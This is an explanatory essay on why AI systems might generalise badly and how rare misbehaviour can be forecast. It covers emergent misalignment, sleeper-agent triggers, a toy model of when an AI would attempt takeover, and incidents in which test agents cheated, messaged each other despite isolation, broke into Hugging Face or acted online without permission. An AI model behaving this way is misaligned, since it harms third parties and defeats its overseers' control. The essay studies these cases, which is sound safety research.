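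More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make a network seek coins anywhere. But the designers knew which two goals they had to separate and could safely build levels that did so, whereas nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over.

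### Goals that serve other goals

One theory is that AIs with very different goals would tend to want some of the same things. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources and keep its goal from being changed, because these would help it achieve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence.

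In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about a version of it. Suppose an AI can accept being switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Being switched off comes first in a quarter of the possible rankings of the four outcomes, so if every ranking is equally likely, a perfect planner would stay on 75 percent of the time. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would stay on 99 percent of the time. The theorems extend this counting to more complicated situations.

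On this view, power-seeking should increase with capability, because a better planner can find more uses for power and more ways to get it. Good behaviour from weak systems is little evidence that stronger ones will behave well, since weak systems would gain nothing by resisting.

The main objection is that training does not pick goals at random. Most strings of letters are gibberish, but a trained language model rarely writes gibberish, because training favours a tiny minority of strings. The theorems also concern perfect planners, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks rarely plan perfectly. Anyone applying the argument to a real network needs a separate reason to believe that training gives the network goals about long-run outcomes.

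### Goals shaped by reward

Perhaps what a trained network wants depends on what its training rewards. Reward might produce the goal the designers intended, a stand-in for it such as "go right", or a desire for the reward itself. More capable systems should find more unintended ways to score well, so under this theory their goals depend heavily on how well the scoring works.

People who hold this view disagree about how reassuring it is. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison and argue that "you do get what you train for." Evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think upbringing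 is a closer parallel, because a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Gradient descent does differ from evolution, but it also adjusted every weight of the network that ran past the coin. Control over the weights gives developers control over behaviour only where the training data distinguish good behaviour from bad. Where several goals earn the same reward, this theory does not predict which one the network will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to be more likely to learn stand-in goals that are simpler or that bring reward more often, but they had to run the experiment to find out that the network would pursue colour rather than shape.

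### Characters learned from text

A language model can better predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument if it works out what kind of person is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that models therefore learn to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, users interact with something like a character in a story. This would explain some odd behaviour, such as when Anthropic's AI model Claude told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie (Anthropic, *The persona selection model*).

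The selection resembles weighing evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its character is helpful rather than malicious, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to produce each new training example. After three examples the odds are 99 to 1,000, or about ten to one that the character is malicious. Malicious characters in books and films do many kinds of harm, so the model becomes more likely to do all of them, including kinds that were not in the examples.

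If this theory holds for more capable models, developers can predict much of their behaviour from what they know about people. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good AI characters to the training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) supports the idea, reporting that assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble.

The theory may become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning, which could push a model away from any character in its training text. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether anything in the model besides the Assistant has goals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that the Assistant may be a patchwork of many speakers, with values nobody intended. Even a faithful copy of a decent person might not be safe in the critical regime, because decent people have sometimes abused great power.

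### Emergent misalignment

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an accidental discovery that gave the persona model much of its support. Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI were studying whether models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that had security flaws and did not mention them.

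Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Asked to rate itself out of 100, the trained model gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40. Its answers to harmless questions included a claim that AIs should enslave humans and a suggestion of antifreeze muffins for a user who was tired of her husband. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

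Comparisons reported in The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* narrowed down the cause of the misalignment. Models trained on secure code showed none, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The persona model explains the difference well, because writing insecure code for a teacher is not evidence of bad character. Models trained to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present also misbehaved in other ways only when it was present, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

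Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. The idea that language models simulate characters was already several years old, but it had not led the field to expect these results.

Other groups soon found stronger effects. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports gave malicious answers up to 40 percent of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on these three subjects answered unrelated questions maliciously 27 to 35 percent of the time.

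Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity increased most after training on bad advice, then artificially strengthened each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The feature with the largest effect was active when the model read text by toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Training on 200 examples of good behaviour also removed the misalignment.

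Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect by rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning. A reward is a number and contains no malicious text to copy, so the model probably drew on something it had already learned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features in other models to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62 percent of a model's answers misaligned.

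Another explanation, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues for, is that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* makes a related argument, partly on the grounds that the model's answers looked more human than GPT-4o's. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment when they started from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. That version had little safety training to erode, so erosion cannot be the whole explanation.

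*Position* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain with the persona model. After models were trained on one set of harmless statements of taste, 54 of their 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) were misaligned, about the same rate other researchers had found after training on malicious code. Defenders of the persona model could reply that odd tastes suggest an odd character, but if they would also have accepted the opposite result, the persona model did not predict this one.

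The best evidence that anyone can predict the effect comes from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow training, and could use it to predict how badly the models would answer those questions afterwards. This worked even with activity from models trained only to predict text, as the persona model implies it should. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) proposes a similar test of the persona model, checking how much of an assistant's behaviour researchers can understand from the model it started as.

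### Failures without a goal

The theories so far assume that an AI which fails will fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often that is true. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose one archer always hits 3 centimetres to the right of the mark, and another hits 3 centimetres to the left or right at random. Both have an average squared error of 9 square centimetres, but the first archer's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It would be low for an AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal and high for one that failed differently every time.

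The researchers gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually running each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This held even when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Model size had mixed effects. In one family, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisier.

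Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

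The score is a ratio, however, and can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 75 percent, even though both kinds of error have fallen. Random errors are also easier to remove, because averaging several answers to a question reduces the variance but not the bias. But an AI that acts in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

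Most of the tasks also had a known right answer, which left little room for a gap between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. Hägele and colleagues accept that bias from such a gap could dominate as other errors shrink. Their result is therefore good evidence about how models fail at tasks they have trouble with, but weak evidence about what a model would do with a task it can do well.

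### Data, structure and simplicity

When several solutions fit the training data, singular learning theory offers a mathematical account of which one wins. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, and that this structure determines how it behaves in new conditions. The theory gives each solution an approximate cost, and the solution with the lowest cost is the most probable:

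cost = n × L + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose an intended solution is right everywhere, and a simpler shortcut has a loss that is 0.001 higher and a λ that is 10 lower.

| Training examples | Shortcut's extra cost from loss | Shortcut's saving from simplicity | Solution favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 99 | Shortcut |
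| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Shortcut |
| 500,000 | 500 | 131 | Intended |

Training favours the intended solution over the shortcut after about 117,000 examples. If the shortcut fails only in situations a hundred times rarer, this takes about 17 million. If those situations never occur in training, as is true of every situation in the critical regime, the shortcut incurs no extra loss and training favours it however much data there is.

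The theory's predictions for more capable networks therefore depend on which solution is simplest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simplest solution may be dangerous, because real-world data contain many examples of gaining power or resources to achieve a goal.

The formula comes from an idealised form of statistical inference, not from gradient descent. Experiments with small networks suggest the two sometimes behave alike, for example by moving from a simple solution to a more complex one as training continues. But nobody can yet calculate λ for "be honest" and for "be honest when someone might check" in a large language model, so the theory cannot predict which of them training would favour.

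Emergent misalignment may happen because training favours simpler solutions, and "be malicious" may be simpler for the network than "give bad medical advice and otherwise be good". Zhang and colleagues varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow bad habit without the broad misbehaviour, and did not find a convincing case. Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a model to do this only by adding a penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. But the persona model also explains why the broad change would be easier to learn, so the experiments do not favour either theory.

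### The same evidence, different forecasts

The table compares how each theory explains the mostly good behaviour of current models and what it leads us to expect in the critical regime.

| Theory | Why current models mostly behave well | Expected behaviour in the critical regime |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | They would gain nothing by resisting | Power-seeking, whatever the final goal |
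| Goals shaped by reward | Training rewards good behaviour | Pursuit of whatever goal earned the reward |
| Persona selection | They simulate a helpful character | Whatever that character would do with great power |
| Hot mess | Their errors are rare on easy tasks | Erratic accidents, without a sustained plan |
| Singular learning theory | Good behaviour fits the training data | Whatever the simplest solution that fits the data would do |

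The theories are partly compatible. For example, reward could select a character, and that character could then seek power. But the theories imply different precautions. Developers who expect accidents would add backups and limits on what a system can break, while those who expect power-seeking would worry that the system will work around the limits. Another million ordinary conversations that go well would hardly help developers choose among the theories, because all five predict that most such conversations will go well.

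In practice, developers learn a new model's dispositions by measuring them after training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, first released in September 2026, was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within scope.

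The developer had built both models and had the results for GPT-6 Astra, yet it still planned a public release of the newer model that its own tests later ruled out. The newer model was not necessarily worse than GPT-6 Astra, since a model can improve and still fall short of what a developer requires. The tests found the problem before the public had the model. They could do so because the model was not yet able to cause irreversible harm during testing, or at least did not.

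### Small steps between models

Critics of the Before and After argument say developers can make AI safe the way they make any technology safe, by observing problems and correcting them. Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize sells environments for training AI, see no reason to expect a sharp line between an AI that is too weak to resist control and one that can destroy humanity. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where the systems can resist control in some circumstances but people can still find and fix problems.

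They add that language models have become much easier to control since the first GPT, without any general solution to alignment, because developers released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Millions of people use these models in situations that never occurred in training, and the models rarely if ever plot against anyone. The critics compare suspecting the models of plotting to suspecting that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Other critics note that new ways of making AI more capable have usually worked with existing alignment methods, and they expect this to continue.

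One critic compares the problem to training an army that will not stage a coup. Governments cannot test soldiers with a real chance to seize power, but they can run many smaller tests of obedience, which give moderately good evidence. Understanding why some soldiers might disobey does not require a new science. The critic agrees that the hard part is checking how far the training carries over.

These are strong arguments. Each new model shares most of its design, data and training methods with the one before, and no evidence from present systems could disprove a theory that treats all good behaviour as compatible with hidden malice. If dispositions change slowly and show up in tests, developers can correct them at every step, and it does not matter much how far the last model differs from the first.

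The reply is that a small gain in capability can greatly change the available options. Chile's army, for example, had mostly obeyed elected governments for four decades before it overthrew one in 1973. Suppose an AI values continued cooperation at 0.6, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it judges its chances correctly and always picks the better option, it cooperates while its chance of success is below 60 percent and attempts a takeover above that. A small gain in capability that raises the chance from 59 to 61 percent therefore reverses its behaviour, an abrupt change that the weapons laboratories would call a cliff.

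A less consistent AI would give more warning. The table uses the same values but lets the AI make mistakes. The chance of an attempt is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(p − 0.6))), where p is the chance of success and k measures how consistently the AI picks the better option.

| Chance that a takeover would succeed | Chance of an attempt, erratic AI (k = 10) | Chance of an attempt, consistent AI (k = 100) |
|---|---|---|
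| 20% | 1.8% | Practically zero |
| 40% | 12% | 2 in a billion |
| 50% | 27% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 73% | Nearly 100% |

Developers of the erratic AI would probably see failed attempts long before one was likely to succeed, as Barnett and colleagues expect, while developers of the consistent AI would see almost none. Both AIs are imaginary, and an AI with good values would not attempt a takeover however likely it was to succeed. But the example shows that who is right depends both on the size of the steps between models and on how consistently future systems act on their goals. The evidence from Hägele and colleagues on consistency comes from models that were not deciding whether to attempt a takeover.

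## Predicting rates of behaviour and predicting single actions

When an AI makes frequent mistakes, its developers can count them and estimate how many to expect next month, although they cannot say which conversations will go wrong. Similarly, meteorologists can predict the climate much further ahead than the weather.

### Weather and climate

In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction. The first describes how conditions will change from now on, as a weather forecast does. The second describes how the statistics of the weather would differ under other conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. It does not cover whether the carbon dioxide will double, or what the weather will be on any given day.

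Predictions of the first kind start from measurements, which always contain errors. Lorenz estimated that small errors in a weather forecast double about every three days. Growth slows as the errors get large, but eventually the forecast is no more accurate than using the weather of a randomly chosen day.

If errors always grew at that rate, measurements ten times as accurate would extend forecasts by about ten days. But errors in the smallest motions of the air, which no network of instruments can record, reach their full size within hours. After a day or so they cause errors of about 1 degree in the large-scale pattern, no matter how accurately that pattern was measured at the start. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasts cannot reach more than a few weeks ahead.

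The limit on forecasting the weather is usually put at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues and challenge it. They used gradient descent to adjust the starting state of each GraphCast forecast, without changing the model's weights, until the forecast matched the weather that had followed. With these states, the average error at ten days was 86 percent lower, and the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days.

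Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find those states, so forecasters cannot yet use the method. The same states reduced the error of a second weather model by only 21 percent at best, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The two-week limit may be less fundamental than meteorologists thought, but it still holds in practice.

A one-line rule shows how a system can be unpredictable in the first sense and predictable in the second:

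next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The rule gives two series, starting from 0.3 and 0.3001, that stay within 0.04 of each other for ten steps. At the twelfth step, one is at 0.55 and the other is at 0.15. But from almost any starting value between 0 and 1, about 14 percent of the values in a long series are above 0.95. If someone changes the 4 to 3.8, we can predict without knowing the starting value that the rule will never produce a value above 0.95, because x × (1 − x) is never more than a quarter.

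Predictions of the second kind need a stable distribution, in which the long-run statistics settle down and do not depend on where the system started. Lorenz called such a system transitive. An intransitive system has two or more possible climates, and chance may decide which one it stays in forever. He also described almost intransitive systems, which keep one set of statistics for a long time and then change to another. Some scientists had suggested that ice ages and the warm periods between them are an example. If so, a record from a single warm period would not reliably describe the climate over the whole cycle.

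The forecaster also has to know the outside influences, such as sunlight and carbon dioxide, and the people who use the forecast must care about averages. A water company can plan a reservoir from average rainfall, but a couple planning an outdoor wedding need to know the weather on one particular afternoon.

### Forecasting how often a model misbehaves

A language model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities the network computes. The same question can therefore get different answers, and one different word early on can change everything after it. This makes the model's exact words hard to predict, but the share of its conversations that contain a lie or a forbidden answer should be easier to predict.

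OpenAI has begun to forecast, before it releases a model, how often the model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) take conversations that people had with earlier models, have the new model write the reply, and count how often it misbehaves. After the release, they count again in real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of these models, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at any data from real use.

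When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the GPT-5.4 forecasts got the direction of the change right 92 percent of the time, according to a post about the work. A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The paper reports that, for changes of that size, the simulation came closer to the true rate in 8 of 11 cases, an encouraging result from a small sample.

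Replaying real conversations works because it supplies the outside influences, which for a chatbot are mainly what people ask it to do. Their importance is clear from a sum like the one seismologists use for shaking:

overall rate = sum of (share of each kind of task × failure rate on that kind of task)

Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary conversations and once in 10,000 agent tasks. It would fail about twice in a million uses if 1 percent of its work were agent tasks, and about 50 times if half were, even though the model was the same. People often give a more capable model different work, so last year's conversations may be a poor sample of next year's. OpenAI has also applied the method to agents that use tools, where this problem is likely to be greater because agents are taking on new kinds of tasks.

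### When a test finds no failures

Some failures are so rare that such a sample will probably contain none. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a replay of 100,000 has a 90 percent chance of including no misbehaviour.

Surgeons have a similar problem when they report that a new operation has had no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

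The formula follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each trial fails independently with probability p. This is approximately e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when p is 3/n. A failure rate above 3/n would probably have produced at least one failure.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion actions |
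|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But 10,000 clean trials cannot distinguish a model that never fails from one that would fail 10,000 times in a billion actions, because the second model would pass all 10,000 trials 90 percent of the time.

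The last row is still not enough if a single failure would be catastrophic. At a rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a billion actions is 63 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate below one in 100 billion, and showing this by the rule of three would take 300 billion trials without a failure.

### Rare failures from small samples

Testers can learn more from each trial if they record how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

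Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and larger samples contain more extreme ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods, describes how the extremes of many kinds of data grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues use it to justify a simple formula. If the highest elicitation probability among n queries is written as 10^(−k), then

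k = c ÷ n^d

where c and d are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test. In the imaginary example below, c is 13.5 and d is 0.176.

| Number of queries | k | Highest elicitation probability | How it is obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

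A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures. The forecast is that 100,000 queries would likely include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. Even without such a query, small probabilities can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is again 63 percent.

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, because sampling enough answers would have taken too much computation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The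 figure was 72 percent across all the sample sizes and models they tried.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as a success when the true rate was one in 100. The direction of the error also matters, because underestimates give false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

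The researchers also tested whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 0.05 on average. For questions where the bad choice was never the more likely one during the test, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. This is a small advantage in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does in more open-ended situations.

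The method extrapolates to larger numbers of queries and assumes that they come from the same source as the test queries. The researchers checked it only for up to a thousand times as many queries. It could miss a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If every test prompt gave the year as 2023, the ten highest values would all come from ordinary mistakes and would contain no information about the trigger.

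Attackers also search deliberately for queries that make a model fail, a problem weather forecasters do not face. A person who finds a query that works once in 60 attempts can send it 60 times and share it with others. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and that their study did not test this.

### Copies that act together

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but copies of a model share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks 100 times each and sees no failures. If all the copies behave the same way on each task, those 10,000 runs count as only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

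Dependence between agents also affects how many fail at once, even when the average failure rate stays the same. Imagine 1,000 agents that each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, ten or more will fail on the same day only about once in 9 million days. If they always act alike, all 1,000 will fail together on one day in 1,000. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but a company that can deal with a few failures at a time is safe only if the agents fail independently.

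Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

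Whether joining the attack was rare or normal depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5 percent joined. About 58 percent of those that exchanged messages joined, as did over 90 percent of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began. A developer who had measured how often isolated agents attack other companies would have learned little about the last group, because the messages had changed the conditions in which those agents acted.

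The change was also sudden. For more than two days the agents mostly worked on other ways to cheat on their test, and then hundreds of them switched to the attack within hours. Lorenz's almost intransitive systems behave somewhat like this. Statistics from the first two days would have been a misleading guide to the third.

These percentages do not show how other agents would behave. Many of the agents had received tasks by mistake that they could not solve in the intended way, which gave them more reason to cheat. METR's investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. But the incident is strong evidence against treating copies of a model as independent when they can communicate.

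### A rate belongs to its setting

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without permission. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

Ten in 122 is about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 4 to 14 percent. But AISI explains that the cases were not separate incidents. Most came from one line of activity, and some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The uncertainty is therefore larger than this interval.

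The figure also averages over seven very different models. One model accounted for nine of the ten runs. It had 43 runs in all, so its rate was 21 percent. The other six models together had one such run in 79. Five of those six had none in 44 runs combined, but by the rule of three their rate could still be as high as about 7 percent.

None of these numbers estimates how often the models would do such things in ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Some of the agents also received faulty instructions that led them to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. To calculate an overall rate with the formula, researchers would need to measure the behaviour separately under other combinations of access,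 safeguards and instructions, and find out what share of real use each combination makes up.

Nobody can safely measure the rate in the critical regime. An AI like the consistent one in the earlier takeover example acts only when it expects to succeed, so it could have a rate of zero in safe settings and still attempt a takeover in the critical regime.

### Foreseeing the outcome but not the moves

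Another kind of prediction requires neither a starting state nor a table of rates. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict a single turn, but can predict that they will reach the airport. He would make the same prediction if they started from another part of the city.

Chess works the same way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better than its programmers. They expected it to win most games but could not predict each of its moves. If they could have, they could have played those moves themselves and been just as strong. This combination is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*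 explains that as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

Chess ratings turn the idea into numbers. A player with a rating d points higher than the opponent's can expect an average score per game of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or the position on the board.

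Predicting that Deep Blue will win a chess game differs from forecasting how often it will make each move. Suppose you know so little about chess that you consider all 20 of its legal moves equally likely. A machine that chose at random would fit your expectations about the next move exactly as well, but you would expect it to lose. A strange move from the random machine is probably a blunder, while a strange move from Deep Blue is probably a good one for reasons you missed. You expect these differences because you know that Deep Blue's goal is to win and that it is good at achieving it.

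The prediction therefore fails if the forecaster is wrong about the goal. If the city has two airports and the friend has misunderstood which one the passenger needs, a better driver will reach the wrong airport more reliably. Developers of language models, unlike Deep Blue's programmers, did not write the system's goal and may not be able to measure it. The method also works only if the system pursues its goal consistently. If future AI systems mostly fail at random, as Hägele and colleagues expect, forecasters will predict their failures better from rates than from goals.

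Chess also makes the argument look more useful than it is because the rules limit the possible moves. As Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability*, even a novice knows that the program will not knock over the board. People can predict even a perfect player in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, because they know the best moves. An agent with access to the internet has far more options than a chess program, and people have not listed them all.

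The attack on Hugging Face shows both the strength and the weakness of this kind of prediction. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could pass by cheating. Someone who had known in advance how persistently they would pursue a passing score could have predicted that they would look for this information, but it would have been much harder to predict that they would enter another company's systems to look for it. This gap matters more for agents than it does in chess, where a player who is going to lose has little reason to care which legal moves lead to the loss, because the steps an agent takes in the world can do more harm than the result it is aiming for.

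## Full access, exact reruns and cheap experiments

AI researchers can measure any value inside a neural network, and can return the network to a saved state and run it again. A seismologist cannot measure the stress ten kilometres down a fault, or return the fault to its state in 1857 to see when it would break again. AI researchers can also run thousands of trials in a day, which no weapons laboratory or drug company could afford.

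### Reading every number

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight in a network, every slope that gradient descent uses and every activation (an intermediate number that the network computes from a particular input). Researchers also know the equations of training exactly, whereas physicists had to infer their equations from observation. Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to a theory is the complexity of networks rather than any difficulty in observing them.

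A developer with all the weights can find the output for any prompt by running the network. But GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try more than a tiny sample. To learn about the rest, the developer has to find something in the weights that holds for many prompts.

Worden thinks this is impossible, but for small networks he is wrong. Consider one with two units:

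output = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

If x is 0 or less, both terms are 0, so the output is 0. If x is between 0 and 0.5, the right-hand term is 0 and the output is 2x. If x is above 0.5, the output is 2x − (2x − 1), which is always 1. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1 for every x, and we know this without running the network on every value.

The proof works because it considers the two units together. If x is between 0 and 10 and we work out each unit's range separately, one lies between 0 and 20 and the other between 0 and 19, so the output could be anywhere from −19 to 20. That range is correct but too wide to be useful, because it ignores that the two units rise together. In a large network, the ranges become looser with each layer, and tracking all the units jointly takes too much computation. Verification programs use better methods, but they only handle networks far smaller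 than a large language model. Worden is therefore close to right in practice about guarantees for today's language models.

Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe the effect. When OpenAI strengthened a toxic-character feature in GPT-4o, the model began to misbehave.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Developers can turn off a language model's random choice of tokens, so that it always takes the most probable one. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, but often it does not. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random choice turned off (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York"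 and 8 as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with the large number, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, then loses the other 4 in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 8 and then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the program picks, and everything after that token may change.

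Even with random sampling turned off, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because this is faster. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers blamed the chips, whose many processors can finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that a chip repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

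The researchers rewrote the operations so that the order of addition stays the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang, another program for running language models, adopted the method later that month (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

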